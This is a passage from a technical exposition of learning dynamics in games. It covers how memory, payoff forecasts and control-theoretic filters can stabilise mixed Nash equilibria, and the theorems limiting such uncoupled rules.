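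Jordan's game is nondegenerate, so the topological theorem does not apply to it. Players who know all the payoffs can calculate its equilibrium and play it. The 2003 theorem matters in this game because uncoupled players cannot coordinate on an equilibrium that depends on payoffs they don't know.

Accepting approximate equilibria only partly removes the topological obstacle. Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, and show that it holds for a set of games with positive volume, so the games need not be degenerate. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their numerical results support values of $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09. But this version makes the demanding assumption that every approximate equilibrium is a rest point. In nondegenerate games, some rules violate this assumption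 by passing through approximate equilibria on their way to an exact one.

This limitation does not apply to random dynamics. Even a rule that picks a uniformly random strategy profile in every round will eventually come close to an equilibrium, though the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the game.

### The cost of computing a convergent rule

The convergent dynamics for nondegenerate games require finding an equilibrium before taking the first step, which is a practical flaw. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, ask whether any convergent dynamics can avoid this. They call a rule locally tractable if the time to calculate one step grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Replicator dynamics are locally tractable, but no known locally tractable rule converges from every starting point in every nondegenerate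 game.

For rules that head straight for a chosen equilibrium, they prove that the two properties conflict. The direction of motion at any point gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and they show how to find the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time. A fast way to calculate the direction would therefore give a fast way to find an equilibrium. This would make every problem in PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists widely doubt that this is possible.

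If a convergent rule were locally tractable and had a Lyapunov function that was quick to calculate, finding a Nash equilibrium would become a local search problem, and PPAD would equal its subclass CLS. This too seems unlikely.

The general case remains a conjecture. A rule whose steps are quick to compute might still need exponentially many of them to converge, so it would not give a fast way to find an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues also show why the usual method of proof is unlikely to work. In their argument, a prover asks what the rule does at a limited number of points, and an adversary answers each question with a step of Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which the prover could have calculated alone. If PPAD problems are hard, the adversary can always produce a convergent rule that agrees with these answers in some game where the prover has failed to find an equilibrium.

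Unlike the 2003 theorem, these results apply to players who know one another's payoff functions. That knowledge makes convergence possible in nondegenerate games, but probably not efficient in large ones.

### Memory in the later theorems

Adding state to a rule avoids the 2003 argument because it changes the trace, but it is much less effective against topological obstacles. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* that continuous deterministic dynamics on a space without holes cannot hold every point of a loop fixed and also draw the whole space uniformly towards the loop. The theorem covers rules that change over time and rules with a finite number of memory variables.

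The obstacle remains if the memory has the same resting value at every equilibrium, or if it rests at the current payoff vector, since each equilibrium has exactly one such vector. In both cases, the rest points of strategy and memory together still form a loop. Rules can avoid the obstacle by using randomness, by jumping, by drifting along the loop or by converging to only one of its points. Memory can also help if it has several resting values for the same equilibrium, arranged so that the combined set of rest points has no hole.

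In the games that Soleymani and colleagues construct, players choose points in a cube rather than from a finite set of strategies. The equilibria are local, meaning that no small change of strategy raises a player's payoff to first order. These equilibria can form a loop even in a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs. This cannot happen in finite two-player zero-sum games, because their equilibria form a convex set.

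*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* also extends the 2003 argument, replacing each player's coin in Jordan's game with a qubit, the basic unit of quantum information. A strategy is then a point in a three-dimensional ball instead of a number between 0 and 1. Each player's equilibrium state again depends only on a payoff parameter of the player before it. The Jacobian is now a nine-by-nine matrix with three blocks of zeros on its diagonal, and the contradiction follows as before.

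The same work also describes an obstacle with no classical counterpart. In its two-player games, Bob has one state that is always best for him, and Alice's best response is the mirror image of that state. A classical player would observe Bob's choice and respond at once, but quantum mechanics does not allow any device to turn an unknown state into its mirror image. If Alice has no memory and her rule must leave the equilibrium fixed in each of four such games, her strategy can never change.

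Alice can solve this four-game problem with two bits of memory. She stores a guess about which game she is in, tests it against Bob's state in each round and changes it when the test fails. But if Bob's target can be any pure state of a qubit, no finite memory is enough for Alice to converge to her best response in every case, even if Bob plays his target from the first round.

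## Adding memory to stabilise a mixed equilibrium

Forgetting old payoffs stabilises smooth fictitious play and discounted scores in matching pennies, but in most games it also moves their rest points away from the Nash equilibrium. A player can avoid this shift by using memory that affects its strategy only while payoffs are changing.

Toonsi and Shamma build such rules by keeping a standard-order rule $f$ and altering the payoffs that it receives:

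$$\dot{x} = f\big(x,\ p + \phi(p, z)\big), \qquad \dot{z} = g(p, z).$$

The list $z$ holds extra numbers that the player updates from its own payoffs, and $\phi$ is a correction computed from them. For every constant payoff vector, $z$ must have a resting value at which $\phi$ is zero. The player then responds to its true payoffs at rest, so the Nash equilibria that were rest points under $f$ remain rest points. The rule is higher-order because of $z$, but still uncoupled because neither $g$ nor $\phi$ refers to any player's payoff function.

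Some rules with memory fail the resting condition. Laraki and Mertikopoulos studied a version of replicator dynamics in which the player responds to the running total of its payoffs instead of its current payoffs. This total keeps changing while payoffs are constant and nonzero. The rule eliminates weakly dominated strategies, which ordinary replicator dynamics can leave in use, but it makes mixed equilibria harder to reach. In matching pennies, the largest real part of its eigenvalues is about 0.71, so play spirals outwards, whereas under ordinary replicator dynamics it circles the equilibrium.

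### Forecasting the payoff

Anticipatory rules use a simple filter:

$$\dot{z} = \lambda (p - z), \qquad \phi = \gamma \lambda (p - z),$$

with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ positive. The memory $z$ is a smoothed copy of the payoff vector that lags behind it by about $1/\lambda$. If a payoff rises steadily at rate $c$, the lag settles at $c/\lambda$, so $\lambda(p - z)$ equals $c$, the payoff's rate of change. The modified payoff is then $p + \gamma c$, which is what the payoff will be $\gamma$ units of time later. For payoffs that change less regularly, the forecast is approximate. When payoffs stop changing, $z$ catches up and the correction disappears.

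Forecasting gives recent payoffs extra weight in a replicator player's scores. The correction $\gamma \dot{z}$ integrates over time to $\gamma z$ plus a constant, so up to that constant, the scores are the player's accumulated payoffs plus $\gamma$ times their recent average $z$.

A forecast gives the player information that its current payoffs lack. Suppose the row player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.7 and the column player with probability 0.5. The row player's payoff vector is $(0, 0)$, so under ordinary replicator dynamics its mixture does not change, even though it is the one out of equilibrium. The column player exploits this mistake by reducing its probability of heads at a rate of 0.2, which changes the row player's payoffs at rates of $-0.4$ and $0.4$. A row player who forecasts its payoffs half a unit of time ahead expects $(-0.2, 0.2)$ and starts to show heads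 less often. The opponent's reaction lets it correct its mixture without knowing the opponent's payoffs.

### The stability test

Near a completely mixed equilibrium, replicator dynamics and projected gradient play reduce to a linear equation $\dot{w} = Aw$. Suppose every player adds the same forecast, and let $\mu$ be an eigenvalue of $A$. A deviation along the corresponding eigenvector then obeys

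$$\dot{w} = \mu w + \gamma\lambda(\mu w - u), \qquad \dot{u} = \lambda(\mu w - u),$$

where $u$ is the lagged copy of $\mu w$ that comes from the players' memories. Solutions proportional to $e^{st}$ satisfy $u = \lambda\mu w/(s + \lambda)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$s(s + \lambda) = \mu\,(s + \lambda + \gamma\lambda s).$$

Each old eigenvalue thus produces two new roots, and the equilibrium is locally stable if every root has a negative real part.

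For two replicator players in matching pennies, $\mu = \pm i$. More generally, suppose $\mu = \pm i\omega$ with $\omega > 0$, as for any pair of eigenvalues that makes play circle. Dividing the equation by $\mu s (s + \lambda)$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{s} + \frac{\gamma\lambda}{s + \lambda}.$$

The left side is $\mp i/\omega$, which has zero real part. If $s$ had a nonnegative real part, the first term on the right would have a nonnegative real part and the second a positive one, so the two sides could not be equal. ($s = 0$ is not a root of the original equation, since the left side would be zero and the right side $\mu\lambda$.) Every root therefore has a negative real part for all positive $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

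$\gamma$ and $\lambda$ still affect the speed of convergence. The table gives the slowest rate of decay for two anticipatory replicator players in matching pennies.

| Forecast length $\gamma$ | Filter speed $\lambda$ | Slowest rate of decay | Time to halve a small deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.19 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
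| 1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 77 |

Forecasting 5 units ahead works less well than forecasting 1 unit ahead because the players react so strongly to any change in payoffs that they nearly cancel it, including changes that would have brought them closer to equilibrium. In the last row, the filter lags by about 10 time units, longer than the 6.3 units the players take to complete a circle, so it estimates the current trend poorly.

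If $\mu$ has a positive real part $\alpha$, the players were already spiralling outwards and the forecast must meet stricter conditions. For a very fast filter, one root is close to $\mu/(1 - \gamma\mu)$ and the other to $-\lambda(1 - \gamma\mu)$. Both have negative real parts when

$$\frac{\alpha}{|\mu|^2} < \gamma < \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

A forecast below this range is too weak to stop the spiral, and one above it causes another instability. The range can be very narrow. Toonsi and Shamma give a three-action coordination game whose completely mixed equilibrium has the eigenvalues $1.17 \pm 0.20i$ under projected gradient play, for which the formula requires a forecast of between 0.83 and 0.85 units of time. They report that anticipation can stabilise this equilibrium, though only from a small region of starting points. If $\mu$ is real and positive, the range is empty and this kind of forecast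 cannot stabilise the equilibrium.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic gradient methods, which machine-learning researchers use in competitive optimisation problems, are a discrete version of the same idea. Toonsi and Shamma derive the connection by updating $z$ in Euler steps of length $1/\lambda$. After such a step, $z$ equals the payoff vector the player has just seen. With $\gamma = 1/\lambda$, the modified payoff in the next round is

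$$p + (p - p^-) = 2p - p^-,$$

where $p^-$ is the previous payoff vector. The player assumes that the latest change will repeat itself. They trace the use of such memory back at least to Tamer Başar, who in 1987 removed oscillations in a zero-sum setting by letting a player respond to two stages of its opponent's history.

Under ordinary exponential weights, play in matching pennies spirals outwards. With the optimistic payoff and a step size of $h$, each round eventually multiplies a small deviation by a factor $\rho$, where

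$$\rho^2 = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4h^2}}{2} \qquad \text{for } h \le \tfrac12.$$

At $h = 0.1$ this factor is about 0.995. Over 500 rounds, a deviation of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0008, whereas under the ordinary rule it grows to about 0.12. Unlike the continuous forecast, the discrete one fails if the players' steps are too large. In matching pennies, the linear calculation gives stability only for $h$ below $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$.

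### Jordan's game with forecasts

The first success in Jordan's game came two years after Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem. In Shamma and Arslan's *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria* (2005), players observe one another's actions but not one another's payoff functions, and they respond to both their opponents' behaviour and its rate of change. In simulations, these rules converged in both Jordan's game and Shapley's game, the two standard examples of failed learning.

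Shamma and Arslan also prove that players who can measure these rates of change exactly can always reach equilibrium. Smooth fictitious play gives an idea of how this works, with a logit equilibrium in place of the Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player responds to where the others will be one unit of time ahead at their current velocities:

$$\dot{x}_i = \sigma\big(P_i(x_{-i} + \dot{x}_{-i})/T\big) - x_i.$$

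Writing $y = x + \dot{x}$ turns this into $y_i = \sigma(P_i(y_{-i})/T)$, so $y$ is a logit equilibrium at every moment. If the game has only one logit equilibrium, $y^*$, then $\dot{x} = y^* - x$ and $x moves in a straight line towards $y^*$, as it could if the players had complete information. But each player's velocity depends on the others' velocities at the same instant, so no player can calculate its own before the others have calculated theirs. Real players have to estimate the rates of change from past observations. For play based on such estimates, Shamma and Arslan give conditions for local convergence, not a general guarantee.

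The root calculation gives similar conditions for players who forecast payoffs. Under replicator dynamics, Jordan's game has the eigenvalues $-0.5$ and $0.25 \pm 0.43i$, so with a fast filter the forecast must be between 1 and 4 units long to stabilise the equilibrium. At $\gamma = 2$ and $\lambda = 10$, the slowest deviations halve about every 2.8 units of time. Without the forecast, deviations double in about the same time.

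The same filter works in the neighbouring game from the 2003 proof, where a change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability of heads to about 0.545. The equilibrium is locally stable under the unchanged rule, so player 1 settles at this probability if play starts nearby. Player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, but any error in player 1's strategy makes player 3 adjust, then player 2. Player 2's adjustment changes player 1's payoffs, which leads player 1 to correct the error.

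In some games a single player with memory is enough. In matching pennies, if only one of two replicator players forecasts, the roots solve

$$s^3 + \lambda s^2 + (1 + \gamma\lambda)s + \lambda = 0,$$

and all of them have negative real parts for any positive $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. In Jordan's game, a forecast by one player among three gradient players leads instead to

$$s^4 + \lambda s^3 + (1 + \gamma\lambda)s + \lambda = 0.$$

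This polynomial has no $s^2$ term. A polynomial whose roots all have negative real parts must have only positive coefficients, so one player's simple forecast cannot stabilise this equilibrium.

A slightly more elaborate filter can stabilise the equilibrium. In Toonsi and Shamma's version, player 1 removes the constant part of its payoffs and then applies the forecast to what remains, with $\lambda = 50$ and $\gamma = 5$. For slowly varying payoffs, the correction is then roughly proportional to the change in the trend. In their simulation, all three players converge to the equilibrium, although players 2 and 3 use ordinary gradient play. Deviations also decay in the linear calculation, with the slowest halving about every 7.6 units of time.

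### A theorem for regular mixed equilibria

Toonsi and Shamma prove that memory can stabilise almost any completely mixed equilibrium of a finite game, given a suitable filter for each player. The equilibrium must be isolated and regular. Regularity means that any small deviation in the players' strategies changes at least one player's payoff differences to first order. Equivalently, the matrix $\mathcal{M}$ that converts strategy deviations into payoff differences is invertible. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that almost all finite games meet a closely related condition.

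Any such equilibrium is locally exponentially stable under some higher-order version of replicator dynamics. If all players start close enough to it, with their memories near the resting values, they converge to it. The theorem doesn't specify how close they must start, and it doesn't cover equilibria that leave some actions unused.

The rule in the theorem passes payoffs through two stages of memory:

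$$\dot{v} = N^{\mathsf T}p - v, \qquad \dot{\xi} = E\xi + F(N^{\mathsf T}p - v),$$

$$\phi = N\big[G\xi + H(N^{\mathsf T}p - v)\big].$$

As in the reduced coordinates, multiplying by $N^{\mathsf T}$ removes the part of the payoffs that is common to all actions. Engineers call the first stage a washout filter. Its output, $N^{\mathsf T}p - v$, responds to changes in payoffs but fades to zero when they are constant. If a payoff difference jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the output jumps to 1 and then decays as $e^{-t}$. So whatever the payoffs are, the memory has a resting value at which the correction is zero.

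The second stage stabilises the mixed equilibrium. Each player has its own matrices $E$, $F$, $G$ and $H$, and may have as many memory variables $\xi$ as necessary. If $G$ is zero and $H$ is a positive number $\gamma$ times the identity matrix, the correction is a simple forecast with $\lambda = 1$.

### Why the filters exist

The proof treats learning as a control engineering problem. To stabilise an unstable system, an engineer connects a controller that receives measurements from the system and sends back corrections. In a game, the system consists of all the players' ordinary learning rules, their washout filters and the payoffs that link them. Player $i$'s measurement is the output of its washout filter, and its correction is $\phi_i$.

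An uncoupled rule needs a separate controller for each player, which reads only that player's payoffs and adjusts only that player's strategy. A single controller that used all the measurements and set all the corrections would couple the players. Engineers call the approach with separate controllers decentralised stabilisation. They face the same problem in power grids, where each station has to act on local readings.

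Davison and Chang published an exact test for it in 1990. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the matrix that describes the linearised system without corrections, and split the players into two groups, $U$ and $Y$. Let $B_U$ describe how the corrections of the players in $U$ affect the system, and $C_Y$ what the players in $Y$ measure. Suitable controllers exist if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} \mathcal{A} - sI & B_U \\ C_Y & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \text{the number of rows of } \mathcal{A}$$

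for every way of splitting the players and every complex number $s$ whose real part is not negative. If the rank is lower for some split and some $s$, the system has a motion proportional to $e^{st}$ that no set of separate linear controllers can remove.

Toonsi and Shamma show that a regular equilibrium passes this test. Player $i$ can move in $k_i - 1$ independent directions, so the strategies and the washout filters each contribute $\ell = \sum_i (k_i - 1)$ variables, and the required rank is $2\ell$. The filter equations contribute $\ell$ to the rank. The players in $U$ add one for each direction in which they can move, because a suitable change in payoffs can move a replicator player with an interior strategy in any direction. The players in $Y$ add the rest, because the rows of an invertible $\mathcal{M}$ are independent, so these players' measurements give independent information.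 In matching pennies, with the row player in $U$ and the column player in $Y$, the rank is $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$, as required.

The case $s = 0$ needs a separate argument because a washout filter cannot detect a constant deviation. At a regular equilibrium, the ordinary rule has no zero eigenvalue, so no deviation can persist unchanged and the matrix $\mathcal{A}$ alone has full rank. Without regularity, the players might drift along a line of strategies on which nobody's payoff differences change, and their filters would not respond.

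The argument extends beyond replicator dynamics to any smooth standard-order rule under which the equilibrium is a rest point, no eigenvalue is zero, and payoffs can push each player's strategy in every direction. Projected gradient play meets these conditions, as do combinations in which some players use replicator dynamics and others use projected gradient play.

### Who has to know the game

During play, each player uses only its own payoff vector. But whoever chooses the matrices $E$, $F$, $G$ and $H$ beforehand must know roughly how every player's payoffs respond to every other player's strategy near the equilibrium, and must choose the filters so that they work together.

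This is a serious limitation, because companies that keep their objectives secret cannot hire a common designer to fit their filters. A designer who knew the game exactly could also compute the equilibrium and tell each player what to play. Toonsi and Shamma acknowledge that such a theorem does not show how agents might construct the matrices. They present their results as evidence that uncoupledness alone does not prevent convergence, not as a description of how people learn or a recommended way to compute equilibria.

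Still, the filters have an advantage over a precomputed equilibrium, because they work even if the designer's knowledge of the payoffs is slightly wrong. The eigenvalues change continuously with the payoffs, so if all their real parts are negative in one game, they are also negative in every game whose payoffs are close enough. The equilibrium may move, but the correction is still zero there, and play that starts nearby converges to it with the same filters.

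No fixed set of filters works in every game, but a filter can tolerate some changes to the payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma tested the single-player filter for Jordan's game by adding random numbers to all the payoffs, with standard deviations of 0.3 in one game and 0.5 in another, and the players still converged in both. They also gave the players a payoff for matching, which was zero in the original game. The players converged with matching payoffs of 0.39, 0.14 and 0.14 but not with 0.88, 0.43 and 0.75, although the equilibrium was at one half for everyone in both cases. The larger payoffs gave the players much less reason to respond to their successors, and the filter no longer suited these weaker responses.

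Sometimes the designer can choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ knowing only the type of game. In two-player zero-sum games with a regular completely mixed equilibrium, the eigenvalues under replicator dynamics are purely imaginary, so any positive $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ stabilise the equilibrium. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* extends this to contractive games with a single population. It adds a linear filter to the accumulated payoffs of replicator dynamics and proves that an isolated interior equilibrium is locally stable if the filter is strictly passive. For a filter with one input and one output, strict passivity means that its response to a steady oscillation lags or leads by less than a quarter of a cycle at every frequency. The anticipatory filter meets this condition because its lag is always less than a quarter of a cycle.

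Its example is rock-paper-scissors, where ordinary replicator dynamics circle and the filtered version spirals in to the equilibrium. The filter there has the transfer function

$$\frac{2s + 3}{s^2 + 3s + 2} = \frac{1}{s+1} + \frac{1}{s+2},$$

which is the sum of two anticipatory filters, one with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ and the other with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$. Nobody has to adjust these numbers to the payoffs. The same work proves convergence from every starting point when the payoff matrix is symmetric and the game is strictly contractive. Ordinary replicator dynamics already converge in those games, though, so the filter is not what makes convergence possible.

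### Memory with realised payoffs

Toonsi and Shamma also adapt the theorem to players who see only the payoff of the action they took. After taking action $a$ and receiving $r$, the player updates every probability by

$$x_\kappa^+ = x_\kappa + \frac{\delta}{t+1}\Big[ r\,(e_{a,\kappa} - x_\kappa) + x_\kappa\big(\tilde{\phi}_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T}\tilde{\phi}\big)\Big],$$

where $e_{a,\kappa}$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The first term is Cross's update. The second is the replicator response to the correction $\tilde{\phi}$, which the player calculates by feeding importance-weighted payoff estimates through its filters.

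A single estimate can be far from the true payoff vector, but because the filters are linear, the average correction equals the one the true payoffs would produce. The mean dynamics therefore coincide with the higher-order replicator dynamics near the equilibrium when the exploration floor is low enough. Since the equilibrium is stable under these dynamics, stochastic approximation implies that, for sufficiently small $\delta$, the random strategies and memories converge to it with positive probability.

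The proof also requires the memories to stay bounded, which they do when the filters are stable on their own. Some equilibria can only be stabilised by unstable filters. For these, Toonsi and Shamma add random noise and a damping term that is negligible near rest and grows with the magnitude of the memory. They reach the same conclusion.

Convergence is not certain because the stability is only local, so play may settle into a cycle or approach another rest point first. Convergence can also be extremely slow with steps of $\delta/(t+1)$. At $\delta = 0.1$, a million rounds cover only about 1.4 units of time in the differential equation, while two replicator players in matching pennies with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$ need 1.6 units to halve a small deviation. Steps of $0.1\,t^{-0.7}$ also satisfy the step-size conditions for stochastic approximation and cover about 21 units in the same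 number of rounds. However, larger steps let in more noise, which the filter amplifies. With these values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, an error in a payoff estimate enters the correction at five times its size.

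## What added memory cannot do

The existence theorem for mixed equilibria shows that filters can be chosen to suit a given game, but no fixed choice of linear filters works for every game. In 2023, Toonsi and Shamma proved that for any linear filters added to projected gradient play, there is a game whose only equilibrium is completely mixed and unstable under the resulting rule.

### Raising and lowering the stakes

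The proof uses versions of Jordan's game, in which three players are arranged in a circle and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. The versions differ only in a positive number $c$ that multiplies player 1's payoffs. Changing $c$ doesn't change anyone's preferences, so in equilibrium each player still chooses each action with probability one half.

When payoff deviations change in proportion to $e^{st}$, a linear filter multiplies them by a factor $C(s)$. For a forecast, this factor is $1 + \gamma\lambda s/(s+\lambda)$. It equals 1 at $s = 0$, because the correction vanishes when payoffs are constant, and it approaches a fixed number when $s$ is very large. Near the equilibrium, each player's deviation $w_i$ then satisfies

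$$s w_1 = -c\,C_1(s)\, w_2, \qquad s w_2 = -C_2(s)\, w_3, \qquad s w_3 = -C_3(s)\, w_1.$$

Multiplying the three equations gives

$$s^3 = -c\, C_1(s)\, C_2(s)\, C_3(s).$$

If $c$ is tiny, three of the roots are close to zero, where the factors are close to 1. These roots are approximately the cube roots of $-c$, and two of them have positive real parts. When the stakes are this low, play changes so slowly that the corrections are almost zero, and the players spiral outwards as they would without memory.

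If $c$ is very large, some roots are far from zero, where the factors are nearly constant. These roots are again equally spaced around a circle, and at least one has a positive real part. Play then changes too fast for the filters' memories to track, so the filters only rescale the payoffs.

In a numerical example, all three players use a filter equivalent to a forecast of one unit of time with $\lambda = 5$. They converge in the original game, but not when player 1's payoffs are multiplied by $c = 5$ or $c = 0.1$. No fixed choice of filter works for every $c$, but a designer who knew $c$ could adjust the forecast. With the same $\lambda$, the linear calculation gives stability for a forecast of half a unit at $c = 5$ and two units at $c = 0.1$.

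Toonsi and Shamma find this result puzzling because convergence theorems usually treat games with the same preferences alike. But the proof requires the filters to be linear. It would not apply to a player who first divided its payoffs by the largest payoff difference it had seen, because that player's filter would not be linear.

### The same payoffs with different opponents

A later theorem by Toonsi and Shamma also covers nonlinear memory. It compares two four-player games. Each player has the same payoff function in both, but some face a different opponent. In the cyclic game, each player's payoffs depend on the next player's strategy, and player 4's depend on player 1's. In the pairwise game, player 1 plays against player 4, and player 2 against player 3.

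The simplest case uses the payoffs of matching pennies. Suppose players 1 and 2 want to match their opponents, while players 3 and 4 want to differ from theirs. The pairwise game then consists of two separate games of matching pennies. In both games, every player chooses each action with probability one half in the completely mixed equilibrium.

With replicator dynamics and linear filters, deviations proportional to $e^{st}$ satisfy

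$$s^4 - C_1 C_2 C_3 C_4 = 0 \quad \text{(cyclic)}, \qquad (s^2 + C_1 C_4)(s^2 + C_2 C_3) = 0 \quad \text{(pairwise)}.$$

At $s = 0$ every factor is 1, so the left sides of the two equations are $-1$ and $+1$. Multiplying both equations by the denominators of the factors turns them into polynomials, whose constant terms still have opposite signs. If all the roots of a polynomial with a positive leading coefficient have negative real parts, its constant term must be positive. So at most one of the two games can be stable, whatever the filters are. With ordinary forecasts, the pairwise game is stable and the cyclic game is not.

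The general theorem requires every player to have the same even number of actions, $\ell$. It also requires players 2 and 4 to have the same equilibrium strategy, so that the two games have the same completely mixed equilibrium. The proof uses the Jacobian of the strategies and memories together. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, changing an opponent's payoffs shows that no player reacts to first order to its own displacement. The Jacobians of the two games then differ only in the order of their columns. Exchanging player 2's strategy columns with player 4's takes $\ell - 1$ swaps. Each swap reverses the sign of the determinant, and $\ell - 1$ is odd, so the two determinants have opposite signs, as do the constant terms of the characteristic polynomials.

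In Toonsi and Shamma's example, each player has four actions and plays each with probability one quarter at equilibrium. Replicator players who forecast their payoffs can reach this equilibrium in the cyclic game but not in the pairwise one.

The failure is less serious here than in Jordan's game, because the players can settle at other equilibria. In the example, the pairwise game has two more. In the matching-pennies version, the cyclic game has a strict equilibrium in which players 1, 2 and 3 show heads and player 4 shows tails. The theorem also assumes that the memory has only one resting value for given payoffs, so it does not cover a player that works out which game it is in, stores the answer and then picks a suitable filter.

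### When only an unstable filter works

In some games, any filter that stabilises a mixed equilibrium must itself be unstable. The smallest example is a coordination game in which two players each choose one of two actions and get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The game has two strict equilibria, where both players get 1, and a mixed equilibrium at one half, where both get 0.5 on average. Under replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are $0.5$ and $-0.5$.

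Forecasts don't help. The equation for anticipatory rules, $s(s+\lambda) = \mu(s + \lambda + \gamma\lambda s)$, rearranges to

$$s^2 + (\lambda - \mu - \mu\gamma\lambda)\,s - \mu\lambda = 0.$$

The product of the quadratic's two roots is $-\mu\lambda$. If $\mu$ is real and positive, this product is negative, so one root is positive for every $\gamma$ and every positive $\lambda$. At $\mu = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the forecast speeds up the escape from equilibrium, raising its rate from 0.5 to about 0.92. If one player chooses an action slightly more often, that action's payoff rises for the other player, who expects a further rise and follows faster.

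No other stable linear filter works either. With any two filters, the roots for this game satisfy

$$s^2 - \tfrac14\, C_1(s)\, C_2(s) = 0.$$

The left side is $-\tfrac14$ at $s = 0$ and becomes positive when $s$ is large. A stable filter's factor is finite and continuous for all $s \ge 0$, so the left side must cross zero at some positive $s$. An unstable filter's factor becomes infinite at a positive $s$, so the left side can jump from negative to positive without crossing zero. This is a simple case of the parity interlacing principle, a test that Youla, Bongiorno and Lu published in 1974 for whether a stable controller can stabilise a given system.

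Abdelraouf and colleagues prove a similar result for a single large population whose agents all use replicator dynamics with the same stable filter. If ordinary replicator dynamics have a positive real eigenvalue at an isolated interior equilibrium, no such filter can stabilise it. Their example has three actions with payoffs

$$F(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} x.$$

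The equilibrium is uniform, and the replicator eigenvalues there are $1$ and $-1$.

### Best response to constant payoffs

An unstable filter can stabilise the coordination game's mixed equilibrium, but it makes the player behave badly in other settings. Toonsi and Shamma test this with the asymptotic best-response property. A rule has the property if

$$p(t) \to \bar p \quad \text{implies} \quad x(t)^{\mathsf T} p(t) \to \max_{y}\, y^{\mathsf T} \bar p,$$

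where the maximum is over all strategies $y$. If one action is best under $\bar p$, the player must end up choosing it with probability 1. If all actions pay the same, the property puts no restriction on the strategy, which may even keep moving.

If a standard-order rule finds a best response whenever payoffs converge, it still does so when the player adds a stable linear filter. When the payoffs converge to $\bar p$, the filter's memory converges to its resting value and its correction to the payoffs fades to zero. The underlying rule then receives payoffs that also converge to $\bar p$, so it finds a best response. This argument fails for an unstable filter, whose memory can grow without limit even when payoffs are constant.

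Toonsi and Shamma's example uses replicator dynamics in the coordination game. Let $D$ be the payoff of the first action minus that of the second, and let $m$ be a player's memory. The players respond to corrected differences $\hat D$ with gains of 20 and 50:

$$\text{Player 1:} \quad \dot m = m - D, \qquad \hat D = D - 20\,(D - m),$$

$$\text{Player 2:} \quad \dot m = 50\,(D - m), \qquad \hat D = D + 50\,(D - m).$$

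Player 2 uses an ordinary forecast of one unit of time. Player 1's filter is unstable, because any gap between $m$ and a constant $D$ grows as $e^t$. Its negative sign also reverses player 1's response to sudden changes. If $D$ jumps by 1, $\hat D$ falls by 19, so player 1 moves away from the action that player 2 has started to favour. For a short time the players behave as if playing matching pennies, and player 2's forecast turns what would be circular paths into inward spirals.

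In Toonsi and Shamma's simulation, both players start by playing the first action with probability 0.75, and that probability settles at 0.5. All four eigenvalues have negative real parts, and the slowest-decaying deviations halve about every 13 units of time.

If player 1 faces constant payoffs of $(1, 0)$ and its memory starts at zero, then $D - m = e^t$ and $\hat D = 1 - 20e^t$, which is negative from the start and quickly becomes more so. If the player initially chooses the better action with probability 0.75, that probability falls to about 0.00001 in half a unit of time. With payoffs of $(0, 1)$, the second action is better, but the player moves toward the first. The gradient version that Toonsi and Shamma studied in 2023 also leads to the worse action.

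This could happen in a real game if an opponent stopped learning. Suppose play has settled at the mixed equilibrium and player 2 then fixes its probability of playing the first action at 0.6. Player 1 could get an average payoff of 0.6 by choosing the first action, but its rule leads it to the second, which gives an average of 0.4.

### A coordination game that a stable filter can handle

Strict equilibria don't always mean that the mixed one needs an unstable filter. In the three-action coordination game mentioned earlier, a forecast of the right length is enough. Toonsi and Shamma give the game these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

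| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: action 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: action 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |

The game has seven equilibria. Three are strict, and one is completely mixed, with $x_1 = (1/2, 1/6, 1/3)$ and $x_2 = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. At the completely mixed equilibrium, the unstable eigenvalues of gradient play are complex, so play rotates as it moves away. The crossing argument doesn't apply because it can only be used to find real roots.

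The table compares this game with others under gradient play, when both or all players use the same forecast and $\lambda$ is very large.

| Completely mixed equilibrium | Eigenvalues without memory | Forecast length that stabilises it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | $\pm 2i$ | Any |
| Jordan's game | $-1$, $0.5 \pm 0.87i$ | 0.5 to 2 |
| Coordination, three actions | $\pm 1.17 \pm 0.20i$ | 0.83 to 0.85 |
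| Coordination, two actions | $\pm 1$ | None |

Strict equilibria also remain attractive when the filters are stable. Toonsi and Shamma sketch a proof of this for gradient play in games where each player's payoff is a sum over pairwise interactions. In the three-action game, players with forecasts can therefore settle at the mixed equilibrium or at a strict one, depending on where they start.

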